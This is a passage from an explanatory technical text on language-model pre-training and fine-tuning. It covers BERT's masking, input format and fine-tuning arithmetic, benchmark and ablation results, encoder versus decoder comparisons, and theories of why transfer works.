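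The 15% masking rate was a compromise between getting enough predictions from each pass over the text and leaving the network enough context to make them. Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, found that 40% worked better than 15% for models the size of BERT-Large, and that even 80% preserved 95% of the fine-tuned performance. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, tried rates from 20% to 50% and found that the best rate depended on the task and the size of the model.

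Masking also makes less use of each text than left-to-right training. A sequence of 512 tokens gives BERT about 77 predictions, while GPT gets one at almost every position. In the experiments by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, left-to-right models were ahead early in training, but masked models generally did better by the end, especially on question answering. Training left to right first and then with masks beat masking alone for the same amount of computation. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026) reports a similar result for adapting existing encoders to medical text, where masking alone is still the standard method.

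### BERT's input and its second task

BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 tokens. Rarer words break into pieces, so the surname "Johanson" becomes "johan" and "son", with a sign on the second piece to show that it continues a word. Every sequence starts with a classification token, CLS, and a separator token, SEP, marks the end of each part. The vector that enters the first layer for each token is a sum:

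input vector = token vector + segment vector + position vector

The segment vector has two possible values, one for the first part of the input (A) and one for the second (B). Training adjusts all three kinds of vector along with the other weights.

During pre-training, A and B are two stretches of text, often several sentences long, that together contain at most 512 tokens. Half the time, B is the text that follows A, and otherwise it comes from a random place in the collection. If A is "the man went to the store", B might be "he bought a gallon of milk" or "penguins are flightless". The network has to tell the two cases apart using its final vector for CLS. Devlin and colleagues added this task, next sentence prediction, because entailment and question answering depend on how two texts relate, which word prediction doesn't directly capture. The total loss is the sum of the losses for word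 prediction and next sentence prediction.

BERT's second pre-training task, next-sentence prediction, turned out to be unnecessary. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, 2024) left it out of ModernBERT, an updated encoder trained on 2 trillion tokens with 30% masking, but kept masked prediction and the CLS and SEP format.

BERT's input format has a practical advantage over GPT's because BERT learns the CLS, SEP and segment vectors during pre-training, over a million updates. GPT's marker tokens first appear in fine-tuning, with random vectors, so the network must learn to use them from the labelled data.

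### Sizes and training data

Google published BERT in two main sizes:

| | BERT-Base | BERT-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 24 |
| Numbers in each token's vector | 768 | 1,024 |
| Attention heads per layer | 12 | 16 |
| Weights | 110 million | 340 million |

In BERT Base, the table of token vectors has about 23 million weights (30,000 × 768), and each layer has about 7 million. Devlin and colleagues made Base the same size as GPT so that they could compare the two, but the match is incomplete because BERT trained on more text and processed four times as many words per update. It trained on the 800 million words of BooksCorpus and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia, excluding Wikipedia's lists, tables and headings.

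Each of the million updates used 131,072 tokens, for a total of about 131 billion tokens, or 40 passes over the collection. For the first 90% of the updates, the sequences were only 128 tokens long. The number of attention scores grows with the square of the sequence length, so 256 sequences of 512 tokens need four times as many as 1,024 sequences of 128, even though both contain the same number of tokens. The remaining updates used longer sequences to train the vectors for the later positions.

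### One sentence pair through fine-tuning

MNLI is a good task for following the procedure in detail. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) built it by showing people a line of text and asking for three sentences, one definitely correct given that line, one possibly correct and one definitely incorrect. These categories became the labels entailment, neutral and contradiction. One MNLI pair in Devlin's slides has the premise "Hills and mountains are especially sanctified in Jainism", the hypothesis "Jainism hates nature" and the label contradiction.

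The developer first puts the pair into BERT's format. In the version of BERT that ignores capital letters, and leaving aside any splitting of rare words, the input is

CLS hills and mountains are especially sanctified in jainism . SEP jainism hates nature . SEP

The first 11 tokens get the segment vector for A, and the last five get the one for B. All 16 then pass through the 12 layers together. Unlike in GPT, "sanctified" and "hates" can each draw on the other, so the network compares the sentences in both directions without an extra component.

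The last layer produces a vector of 768 numbers for each token. The developer keeps only the one for CLS, which Devlin and colleagues call C, and multiplies it by a new table of weights W with one row for each label:

p = softmax(C Wᵀ)

W has 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights, about 0.002% of the network. They are the only ones that start from random values.

Suppose the three scores in C Wᵀ are 0.2 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 1.1 for contradiction. Softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.21, 0.28 and 0.51. The correct label is contradiction, so the loss is −log 0.51, or about 0.67. With random new weights, the probabilities might have started near one third each, giving a loss of about 1.10.

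To lower the loss, the training program needs its slope with respect to each score. For softmax this is simply the probability minus the target, where the target is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others:

| Label | Probability | Target | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Neutral | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Contradiction | 0.51 | 1 | −0.49 |

The program multiplies these slopes by C to get the corrections for W. The row for contradiction moves towards C, and the other two rows move away from it. The program also multiplies the slopes by the rows of W to get the correction for C, which it passes down through all 12 layers to the vectors for tokens such as "jainism" and "hates". No layer is frozen, so fine-tuning can adjust any of the 110 million weights.

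In practice, the program averages the corrections over a batch of 32 pairs before each update. Three epochs take about 36,800 updates on MNLI and fewer than 240 on RTE, which has about 2,500 pairs. As with ULMFiT, each task needs its own complete set of weights.

Other classification tasks need only small changes. To classify a single text, the developer leaves part B empty. To find names in a text, the developer applies the new output layer to every token's final vector, not just to C.

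### From classifier to question answerer

SQuAD asks for a stretch of text from a passage, so a fixed set of labels would not work. The developer puts the question in part A and the passage in part B and adds two new vectors of 768 numbers, a start vector S and an end vector E. These 1,536 numbers are the only new weights. If Tᵢ is the final vector for token i, the probability that the answer starts there is

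Pᵢ = exp(S · Tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(S · Tⱼ)

The sum runs over the tokens of the passage. The dot in S · Tᵢ means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives a high score when the vectors point in similar directions. The same formula with E in place of S gives the probability that the answer ends at a token.

Take the question "Who was Jim Henson?" and the passage "Jim Henson was a puppeteer", with these invented scores:

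| | jim | henson | was | a | puppeteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start score | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| End score | −0.3 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 2.5 |

A span's score is the start score of its first token plus the end score of its last, and the end can't come before the start. "A puppeteer" scores 2.0 + 2.5 = 4.5, and "puppeteer" alone scores 3.9, so the system returns "a puppeteer". The training loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the correct start's and correct end's probabilities. Here those probabilities are about 0.50 and 0.76, so the loss is about 0.97.

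A later version of SQuAD includes questions that the passage doesn't answer. Devlin and colleagues handled these by letting CLS stand for "no answer". The no-answer score is S · C + E · C, and the system returns a span only if the best span's score exceeds it by a set margin.

### What fine-tuning costs

Devlin and colleagues recommend trying a few settings and keeping whichever does best on held-out data:

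- 16 or 32 examples per update
- a learning rate of 0.00005, 0.00003 or 0.00002
- two, three or four epochs

That makes 18 combinations. The choice among them mattered much less for datasets with more than 100,000 examples than for small ones, and fine-tuning BERT-Large was sometimes unstable on small datasets.

Reproducing any result in Devlin and colleagues' paper from the published weights took at most an hour on one Cloud TPU, a rented unit of Google's AI chips, or a few hours on a GPU. Training a good SQuAD system took about 30 minutes. Pre-training took four days on four Cloud TPUs for BERT-Base and on 16 for BERT-Large, or 384 and 1,536 unit-hours respectively. The documentation for Google's code, *Smaller BERT Models* (2020), describes a cheaper way to pre-train the Base model, which took about two weeks on a single Cloud TPU and cost about $500 in 2018.

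Wang, Na and colleagues (2023), in *Energy and Carbon Considerations of Fine-Tuning BERT*, made a more direct comparison by running both stages of BERT-Base on the same machine. They used four GPUs for pre-training, without next sentence prediction, and one for fine-tuning:

| Training run | Time | Energy (kWh) | Runs for the energy of one pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 357 hours | 368 | 1 |
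| Fine-tuning on MNLI | 1 hour 52 minutes | 0.938 | 392 |
| Fine-tuning on SQuAD | 1 hour 3 minutes | 0.537 | 685 |
| Fine-tuning on IMDb | 18 minutes | 0.151 | 2,441 |
| Fine-tuning on RTE | 59 seconds | 0.008 | about 45,000 |

The saving depends heavily on the amount of labelled text, and it shrinks if the developer searches for good settings. Trying all 18 combinations of settings on MNLI would use roughly 17 kWh, nearly 5% of the pre-training energy. Wang and colleagues point out that far more people fine-tune than pre-train, so the total energy for fine-tuning across all users can be considerable.

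Many early users were limited more by memory than by the few hours that fine-tuning was said to take on a GPU. *Smaller BERT Models* reports that most of the BERT-Large results could not be reproduced on GPUs with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory. At the usual input length for SQuAD, a 12-gigabyte card could not train BERT-Large on even one example at a time. BERT-Base did fit, and could learn a paraphrase task with 3,600 examples in a few minutes. In March 2020 Google added 24 smaller models for people with less computing power, the smallest with two layers and vectors of 128 numbers.

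## What benchmarks and ablation experiments show about the gains

ELMo, ULMFiT, GPT and BERT set records on public benchmarks, and those records did much to persuade researchers that pre-training worked. A record shows that one complete system beats the others, but not which part of the system is responsible. To find out, researchers run ablations, in which they remove or replace one component, train the system again and measure how far the score drops.

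### The records of 2018

Peters and colleagues added ELMo to existing models for six tasks and beat the best published single model on each:

| Task | Previous best | Model without ELMo | Model with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (SQuAD) | 84.4 | 81.1 | 85.8 |
| Sentence inference (SNLI) | 88.6 | 88.0 | 88.7 |
| Who did what to whom | 81.7 | 81.4 | 84.6 |
| Which phrases refer to the same thing | 67.2 | 67.2 | 70.4 |
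| Finding names in news text | 91.93 | 90.15 | 92.22 |
| Sentiment in five grades | 53.7 | 51.4 | 54.7 |

The last two columns give the fairest measure of ELMo's contribution, which ranges from 0.7 points on SNLI to 4.7 on SQuAD. The margins over the previous records are smaller, and the 0.1-point margin on SNLI is less than the standard deviation of 0.17 across five runs of the same model. Two of the earlier records also used pre-trained context vectors, from CoVe for sentiment and from an earlier language model by Peters's group for finding names.

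ULMFiT lowered the error on IMDb from the previous best of 5.9% to 4.6%. A single forward model got 5.3%, so slightly more than half of the improvement came from averaging the forward and backward models. Howard and Ruder state in their abstract that they cut errors by 18–24% on most of their datasets, but their tables show this for only three of the six: IMDb, AG news topics and the two-way version of Yelp reviews. On two others the cuts were 4.8% and 2.0%. On TREC-6, where the task is to sort questions by type, the error fell from 3.9% to 3.6%. That is a difference of one or two questions out of 500, which Howard and Ruder acknowledge is not statistically significant.

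GPT improved on the best published results for 9 of 12 datasets and raised the official GLUE score from 68.9 to 72.8. BERT-Large reached 80.5 a few months later. Devlin and colleagues give these test scores for the separate tasks:

| Task | Training examples | GPT | BERT-Base | BERT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference (MNLI) | 392,000 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 86.7 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 363,000 | 70.3 | 71.2 | 72.1 |
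| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 108,000 | 87.4 | 90.5 | 92.7 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 67,000 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| Grammatical judgement (CoLA) | 8,500 | 45.4 | 52.1 | 60.5 |
| Similarity of sentences (STS-B) | 5,700 | 80.0 | 85.8 | 86.5 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 3,500 | 82.3 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| Sentence inference (RTE) | 2,500 | 56.0 | 66.4 | 70.1 |
| Average | | 75.1 | 79.6 | 82.1 |

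(The average also counts a second MNLI test set. It leaves out one faulty GLUE task, so it is higher than the official score.)

BERT-Base is the same size as GPT, so 4.5 points of BERT-Large's 7-point gain over GPT did not require a bigger network. The improvement from GPT to BERT-Base was generally larger on the small datasets than on MNLI and QQP.

### Taking pre-training away

The most direct ablation is to train the same network on the same labelled data from random weights. When Radford and colleagues did this with GPT's transformer, the average over eight GLUE tasks fell from 74.7 to 59.9. About two-thirds of the drop came from STS-B, where the score fell from 82.0 to 30.9, and CoLA, where it fell from 45.4 to 18.9. On MNLI, which has hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 75.7%. RTE lost only 2.2 points, but even the pre-trained GPT did little better than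 chance on that two-label task.

Radford and colleagues also tried transferring only some of the pre-trained layers. Each additional layer improved the results on MNLI and on a set of school exam questions, and they reported a benefit of up to 9% on MNLI from transferring the whole network. In 2016, Mou and colleagues had found that almost nothing except the word vectors helped when transferred between dissimilar tasks.

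Howard and Ruder's ablations separate two sources of pre-training text, because ULMFiT trains its language model first on Wikipedia and then on the task's own documents. Three of their comparisons together give the error, in percent, with both stages, either one or neither:

| Language-model training | IMDb | TREC-6 | AG news |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.93 | 13.36 | 6.81 |
| Wikipedia only | 6.99 | 6.38 | 6.09 |
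| Task text only | 5.63 | 10.67 | 5.52 |
| Both | 5.00 | 5.69 | 5.38 |

The error rates here are from a held-out tenth of the training data, for forward models only. On TREC-6, which has just 5,500 short questions, pretraining on Wikipedia nearly halved the error, from 10.67% to 5.69%. On IMDb and AG News, training the language model on the task's own text helped more than pretraining on Wikipedia. For models already trained on that text, Wikipedia pretraining lowered the error by only another 0.63 and 0.14 points, respectively.

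In 2022 Kundan Krishna and three colleagues pre-trained transformers from random weights on only a task's training text, then fine-tuned them on the same dataset. They compared these with the same kinds of model pre-trained on books and Wikipedia, roughly 10 to 500 times as much text. The task-only models did better on seven of ten classification datasets with one type of model and on five with another. On datasets like these, much of the benefit that people attribute to knowledge from a large general collection may come from the word-prediction exercise itself. Developers still have good reason to download weights, since pre-training on each task's text means paying for pre-training each time.

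Pre-training saves the most labelling work when there are few labels. With 100 labelled IMDb reviews, ULMFiT matched a classifier trained from scratch on 1,000, and when it could also use 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched one trained on 10,000. The corresponding figures for AG News were 2,000 and 5,000 labels. These ratios somewhat overstate the saving, because Howard and Ruder had tuned their settings on a labelled IMDb validation set, which a developer with only 100 labels would not have. ELMo gave a similar saving on the task of labelling who did what to whom, where a model with ELMo and 1% of the training data did about as well as one without ELMo and 10% of the data. With the full data, the model without ELMo reached its best score after 486 epochs, and the model with ELMo passed that score after 10.

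Pre-training can make almost no difference. Google's 2019 T5 project, a large comparison of pre-training methods, tested a transformer that reads one text and writes another. The model averaged 83.3 on GLUE with pre-training and 66.2 without it. On English-to-French translation, where it had millions of labelled sentence pairs, it scored 39.8 either way.

### Architecture, direction and size

GPT differed from ULMFiT in its network as well as its training text, and part of its success came from that network, a transformer. To measure the transformer's effect, Radford and colleagues put a single-layer LSTM with 2,048 units through the same procedure. The LSTM's average score was 69.1, against 74.7 for the transformer. On MNLI, the pre-trained LSTM scored 73.7%, lower than the 75.7% the transformer scored without pre-training.

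BERT changed the direction of prediction and added next sentence prediction. Devlin and colleagues tested both changes by pre-training variants of BERT-Base on the same data, and obtained these scores on development sets, which are labelled examples held out for checking a model:

| Version | MNLI | QNLI | MRPC | SST-2 | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete BERT-Base | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 88.5 |
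| No next sentence prediction | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| Also left to right | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 92.1 | 77.8 |
| Left to right, with an LSTM on top | 82.1 | 84.1 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 84.9 |

How much a model's scores drop when it processes text only from left to right depends heavily on the task. The drop is half a point on sentiment and 1.8 points on MNLI, but 10.1 points on SQuAD, where the model has to score each token without the words that follow it. Adding a new bidirectional LSTM on top, which supplies some of that context, recovered 7.1 of the points lost on SQuAD.

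The left-to-right variant also helps separate the effect of BERT's training method from that of its larger collection of text. It scored 82.1% on the MNLI development set, and GPT had scored 82.1% on the test set after training on about a quarter as much text. The extra text and larger batches therefore seem to have done little for MNLI on their own. The comparison is rough because the two systems also differed in input format and fine-tuning settings.

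Later research has not supported the case for next sentence prediction. Devlin and colleagues concluded that removing it hurt performance significantly, most clearly on QNLI. In 2019, researchers at Facebook and the University of Washington repeated the test for RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT. They found that models without the task did as well or slightly better, as long as the input was continuous text. They suggested that the original ablation may have removed the task's training loss but kept its input format of two separate segments.

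Devlin and colleagues also trained BERT in six sizes and averaged five fine-tuning runs for each:

| Layers | Numbers per vector | Attention heads | MNLI | SST-2 | MRPC | Perplexity on hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 768 | 12 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 79.8 | 5.84 |
| 6 | 768 | 3 | 80.6 | 90.7 | 82.2 | 5.24 |
| 6 | 768 | 12 | 81.9 | 91.3 | 84.8 | 4.68 |
| 12 | 768 | 12 | 84.4 | 92.9 | 86.7 | 3.99 |
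| 12 | 1,024 | 16 | 85.7 | 93.3 | 86.9 | 3.54 |
| 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 86.6 | 93.7 | 87.8 | 3.23 |

Each increase in model size improved results on all three tasks, surprisingly even on MRPC, which has only 3,600 labelled pairs. But a bigger model also needs more computation for each update, so the experiment does not separate the effect of size from the effect of computation.

### More text and longer training

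RoBERTa showed that much of the progress after BERT required no new architecture. It kept BERT-Large's design and masked language modelling, but dropped next sentence prediction and used much larger batches of full-length sequences. On roughly the same books and Wikipedia text, MNLI accuracy rose from BERT-Large's 86.6% to 89.0%. Using ten times as much text for the same number of updates raised it to 89.3%, and then training for five times as many updates raised it to 90.2%. The largest gain came from better training on about the same text, so BERT had been considerably undertrained. Several systems released between BERT and RoBERTa were reported to gain from new objectives, but they had also used more text or computation, so their leaderboard scores could not show whether the objectives had helped.

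The T5 researchers tried to avoid this problem by changing one factor at a time. With model size and training text fixed, models trained to fill in hidden words averaged about 83 on GLUE, against 80.7 for those trained on a form of left-to-right prediction and 73.2 for those trained to put shuffled words back in order. Different ways of hiding the words made little difference. The broad type of objective therefore mattered much more than the variations within a type, which many papers of the time were about.

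Later encoders have widened the gap. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, evaluated old and new models with one fine-tuning procedure. BERT-Base averaged 84.7 on GLUE and BERT-Large 85.2. The researchers' own 2025 encoder with 68 million weights averaged 87.2, although it is only a fifth of BERT-Large's size. It had trained on about 2 trillion tokens, some 15 times as many as BERT, and its architecture was also newer, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes. (These averages come from a different set-up than the official scores of 2018 and are not comparable with them.)

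### Continuing on text from the domain

A developer who can't afford to pre-train a model can still continue the pre-training of a downloaded one on text from a particular field. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues tested this in 2020 by continuing RoBERTa's masked training on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news or product reviews before fine-tuning. The extra training helped most when the field's text was very different from RoBERTa's original training text. The score rose from 63.0 to 75.4 on a small task that involved identifying the purpose of citations in research papers, but did not change on AG News.

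Touchent and de la Clergerie provide recent figures for medical text. They started from ModernBERT and its French counterpart and continued with masked prediction on 10 billion tokens or more:

| Base-size model | 8 French tasks | 11 English tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No further pre-training | 56.7 | 74.9 |
| Masked prediction on medical text | 58.9 | 77.3 |
| Left-to-right prediction, then masked | 61.6 | 77.8 |

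The gains varied widely between tasks. In English, the score for identifying patients' conditions from long clinical records rose from 48.4 to 61.3, while the score for a task on how chemicals and proteins interact rose only from 89.5 to 90.4. Using 50 billion tokens instead of 10 billion raised the English average for masked prediction by only 0.4 points.

Touchent and de la Clergerie think the left-to-right stage helped more in French because the French base model had seen no medical text, whereas ModernBERT probably had. This is plausible, but ordinary masked training improved the two languages by similar amounts, and the French and English tasks differ. A comparison within a single language would test the idea better.

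The averages in the French results can also mislead. CamemBERT-bio, an older medical model, averaged only 38.3, far below the general-purpose ModernCamemBERT. It can take in only 512 tokens, which cuts off most of a long clinical document, but it had the best scores of all the models on the two tasks of finding medical terms in short texts.

### Encoders and decoders on matched data

BERT and GPT differed in too many ways for their scores to show whether an encoder or a decoder is the better starting point. Weller and colleagues trained encoders and decoders in matched pairs, with sizes from 17 million to 1 billion weights. Each pair shared the same data, architecture and procedure, except for the attention pattern and the prediction task.

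An encoder with 150 million weights scored 89.2% on MNLI, while a decoder with 400 million scored 88.2%. Encoders also did better at retrieval, or finding the passages relevant to a query. Decoders were better on average at tasks that require generating text. Bidirectional pre-training therefore still helps classification in a much fairer test than BERT's own ablation, and at a far larger scale.

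Large decoders are much more common than large encoders, so developers often convert a decoder into an encoder by training it further to predict hidden words. Weller and colleagues found that converted decoders still did worse than ordinary encoders after 50 billion tokens of this training. On MNLI, a converted decoder with 1 billion weights scored lower than an ordinary encoder with 400 million. The difference on retrieval was small. Among models with 400 million weights, the converted decoder scored 41.4 and the ordinary encoder 42.2.

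Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion in the same month. On text classification, a decoder converted with masked training beat an encoder with the same total amount of training, and on question answering and retrieval the two were about equal. Weller and colleagues attribute the conflict to the length of the original pre-training, which was 100 billion tokens in the Gisserot-Boukhlef study and about 2 trillion in theirs, giving the early lead of left-to-right training more time to fade.

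The explanation fits the learning curves that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues report, but the two studies also differed in other ways. Both used about 50 billion tokens for conversion. That was a third of all the training in Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' study but only about a fortieth in Weller and colleagues', so the latter's decoders had proportionally much less opportunity to change. Weller and colleagues also used a variant of masked prediction designed for decoders. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues fine-tuned for at most 1,000 steps, which covers less than a tenth of MNLI and may favour models that adapt quickly.

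For a classifier with under a billion weights, a model trained as an encoder from the start is still a safer choice than a converted decoder. Few larger encoders are available, and converted decoders with 7 billion weights or more lead the text-embedding rankings. Weller and colleagues expect that an encoder with 3 billion weights would beat these decoders, but they tested models only up to 1 billion.

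### Frozen or fine-tuned

BERT made it possible to compare feature extraction with fine-tuning on the same weights. For finding names in news text, Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Base and got an F1 of 96.4 on the development set. They then froze it, joined the vectors from its top four layers and trained a two-layer LSTM on them, which got 96.1. The choice of layers mattered more than the choice between freezing and fine-tuning. The top layer alone gave 94.9, and the input vectors, which contain no context, gave 91.0. (In their separate test of masking rules, the same two methods scored about a point lower, and the paper does not explain why.)

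Peters and Ruder then tested both methods on seven tasks, together with Noah Smith. In this comparison Peters and colleagues obtained the following test scores:

| Task | ELMo, frozen | ELMo, fine-tuned | BERT-Base, frozen | BERT-Base, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 91.7 | 91.9 | 92.2 | 92.4 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 91.8 | 91.2 | 93.0 | 93.5 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 79.6 | 76.4 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
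| Inference (SICK-E) | 86.3 | 83.3 | 84.8 | 85.8 |
| Similarity (SICK-R) | 86.1 | 83.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 76.0 | 74.7 | 78.1 | 84.8 |
| Similarity (STS-B) | 75.9 | 75.5 | 82.9 | 87.1 |

Freezing the pre-trained model and fine-tuning it give nearly equal results on tasks with single texts. On sentence pairs, ELMo does better frozen and BERT does better fine-tuned, by as much as 6.7 points on MRPC. Peters, Ruder and Smith attribute this to how closely the pre-training task resembles the downstream task. BERT's next sentence prediction, unlike ELMo's pre-training, compares two pieces of text, as similarity tasks such as MRPC do.

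They also mention the rival explanation that transformers are better suited than LSTMs to comparing two sentences. This explanation now looks stronger, because GPT, a transformer with no next sentence task, also fine-tuned well on sentence pairs, as did RoBERTa. Most of the scores for fine-tuned BERT come from Devlin and colleagues' paper, so some of the differences may be due to how the two groups trained their models.

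The frozen models needed large task networks to perform this well. Frozen ELMo with only a simple output layer scored 91.9 on the development set for finding names, and adding a bidirectional LSTM raised the score to 95.5. Fine-tuned ELMo reached 95.5 without the LSTM and did slightly worse with it. Fine-tuning thus made the extra network unnecessary, and for BERT it gave equal or better accuracy.

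Training only a small new output layer on a frozen pre-trained network can give worse results than training from scratch. When Howard and Ruder did this with ULMFiT, the error on TREC-6 was 16.09%, compared with 13.36% for a classifier trained from scratch. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network lowered the error to 6.86%, and their full procedure, which uses three special techniques, lowered it to 5.69%.

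### How quickly the benchmarks filled up

BERT passed some estimates of human performance in 2018. An ensemble of seven BERT models, trained with extra questions from another dataset, reached an F1 of 93.2 on SQuAD, against 91.2 for people. On SWAG, which tests the ability to choose the most plausible continuation of a sentence, BERT-Large scored 86.3% and a human expert 85.0%. But the expert answered only 100 questions, which gives a standard error of about 3.6 points, and a group of five annotators scored 88.0%.

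GLUE was released in spring 2018, and by summer 2019 several systems, including RoBERTa, had passed its estimated human score of 87.1. By then, a group including GLUE's creators had released SuperGLUE, a harder set of tasks with an estimated human score of 89.8. T5 scored 88.9 on it within months, and other systems passed the human score in January 2021. When models score near a benchmark's ceiling, their scores are little help in judging which is better. In Weller and colleagues' results, increasing model size from 400 million to 1 billion weights raised the average GLUE score only from 90.8 to 91.6.

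The single averaged score also hid problems with individual tasks. One of the nine GLUE tasks, WNLI, was so badly constructed that every trained system had scored below the 65.1% available by always giving the more common answer. Devlin and colleagues submitted that answer for every example. A leaderboard entry also reflects a best effort rather than a typical run. On small datasets, Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Large several times and submitted the run that did best on development data, so a developer who fine-tunes the model only once may well get a lower score.

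## Theory and probing studies of why text prediction transfers

Ablations measure how much pre-training raises scores, but they don't explain why learning to predict words helps a network judge film reviews or spot paraphrases. Researchers have offered three main explanations. The first is that many tasks can be restated as word prediction. The second is that pre-training may leave the weights so close to good solutions that a small adjustment is enough. The third, argued by Ruder, is that predicting words well may require knowledge of grammar and meaning, which other tasks can reuse. All three could be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about where transfer fails.

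### Tasks restated as word prediction

When "This film was" follows the review "Two hours of my life I will never get back", a good language model should give "bad" a higher probability than "good" as the next word. Comparing the two probabilities classifies the review's sentiment, even though nobody trained the model on sentiment. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) formalized this observation as a theorem about left-to-right language models in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*.

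Let p(w | s) be the true probability that word w follows the text s. The theorem concerns classifiers that multiply each word's probability by a fixed weight and add up the results:

score(s) = Σ v_w · p(w | s), summed over all words w

In the example, v is +1 for "good", −1 for "bad" and 0 for every other word, and a positive score means a positive review. A more detailed classifier would also weight words such as "great" and "dull". Saunshi and colleagues call a task "natural" if some classifier of this kind does well given the true probabilities. Their central assumption is that the task is natural, which depends on the language and the task, not on any particular network.

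A real model only approximates the true probabilities. If a classifier uses the model's probabilities instead, the theorem limits its loss on the task:

task loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε / γ)

- τ is the loss that a classifier of this kind can achieve with the true probabilities.
- B is the largest weight, ignoring its sign, that the classifier may give to any word.
- ε is the gap between the model's average word-prediction loss and the lowest possible loss.
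- γ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the pre-training text covers the task's text. If a hundredth of the pre-training text consists of reviews like those in the task, γ is at least 0.01.

The proof starts from the fact that a small ε means the model's probabilities are close to the true ones on average. Since no weight exceeds B, the score can be wrong by at most B times the total error in the probabilities. Dividing by γ covers the case where the model makes most of its errors on the task's kind of text.

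With B = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 1, the second term is about 0.14. With γ = 0.01 it is 1.41, more than the 0.69 loss from guessing between two labels. B would also usually have to be well above 1, because any single word such as "good" tends to have a low probability. The theorem therefore gives no useful numerical guarantee for a real model, but it identifies what transfer should depend on. It also implies that better word prediction improves transfer with diminishing returns, since cutting ε to a quarter only halves the second term.

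Tests with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 successor to GPT, supported Saunshi and colleagues' assumption. The probabilities of a small set of relevant words were enough to classify text fairly accurately. But the theorem covers only a fixed language model with a simple classifier on top, so it does not directly apply to fine-tuning or to BERT's masked prediction.

The theorem also predicts that transfer should be poor when the labels have little to do with which words would come next, because τ is then large, and when the task's text is unlike the pre-training text, because γ is then small. The second prediction fits the earlier finding that further pre-training on a field's own text helps most when that text is unfamiliar. Lu and colleagues reported in 2021 that pre-training on language can also help with images and protein folding. This result is harder to explain with the theorem because neither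 task has an obvious next word. *An empirical study of task and feature correlations* (2025) cites the result and calls the question of how and why transfer works "largely unanswered".

### A starting point close to many solutions

Fine-tuning BERT-Base adjusts 110 million weights, sometimes with only a few thousand labelled examples, and one might expect severe overfitting. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how many independent adjustments the task really needs. Instead of training all D weights directly, they trained a much shorter list of d numbers:

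θ = θ₀ + P θ_d

Here θ₀ holds the pre-trained weights and θ_d holds the d trainable numbers, which start at zero. P is a fixed random table that spreads each of those numbers over all D weights. Suppose a network has three weights, 0.5, −0.2 and 1.0, and one trainable number, for which P contains 0.3, −1.1 and 0.4. Setting the number to 0.5 changes the weights to 0.65, −0.75 and 1.2. Training can move the weights only along the line through these two points. With d numbers, the weights can move in d directions, all picked at random without regard to the task.

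Aghajanyan and colleagues looked for the smallest d that reached 90% of the score from full fine-tuning, and called it the intrinsic dimension. If full fine-tuning gives 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%. In one version they used some of the d numbers to scale the changes to each layer:

| Model | MRPC | MRPC, layers scaled | QQP | QQP, layers scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,861 | 1,608 | 9,295 | 8,030 |
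| BERT-Large | 2,493 | 1,037 | 1,389 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 322 | 207 | 774 | 774 |

The 207 numbers for RoBERTa-Large on MRPC take up less than a kilobyte. The directions were random, so better ones might require even fewer numbers.

The 90% target is more lenient than it sounds, however. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa-Base on QQP from random weights and got 81.5%, against 91.3% with pre-training. The 90% target is therefore 82.1%, barely above the score without pre-training. On MRPC, the scores were 70.3% without pre-training and 89.1% with it, so the target is 80.2%, about halfway between them. Training a few hundred numbers thus recovers most of the score, but not necessarily most of the benefit of pre-training.

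Aghajanyan and colleagues pre-trained RoBERTa-Base again and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 updates. This dimension fell steadily, although pre-training used none of the tasks' labels. Easy tasks, such as sorting positive from negative Yelp reviews, needed fewer dimensions than ANLI, an inference dataset designed to be hard for models. Among published models, larger ones generally needed fewer dimensions, but the models also differed in how they were pre-trained.

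A small d also gives a theoretical reason to expect good results on new examples. For m labelled examples, Aghajanyan and colleagues derive

test error ≤ training error + O(√(d / m))

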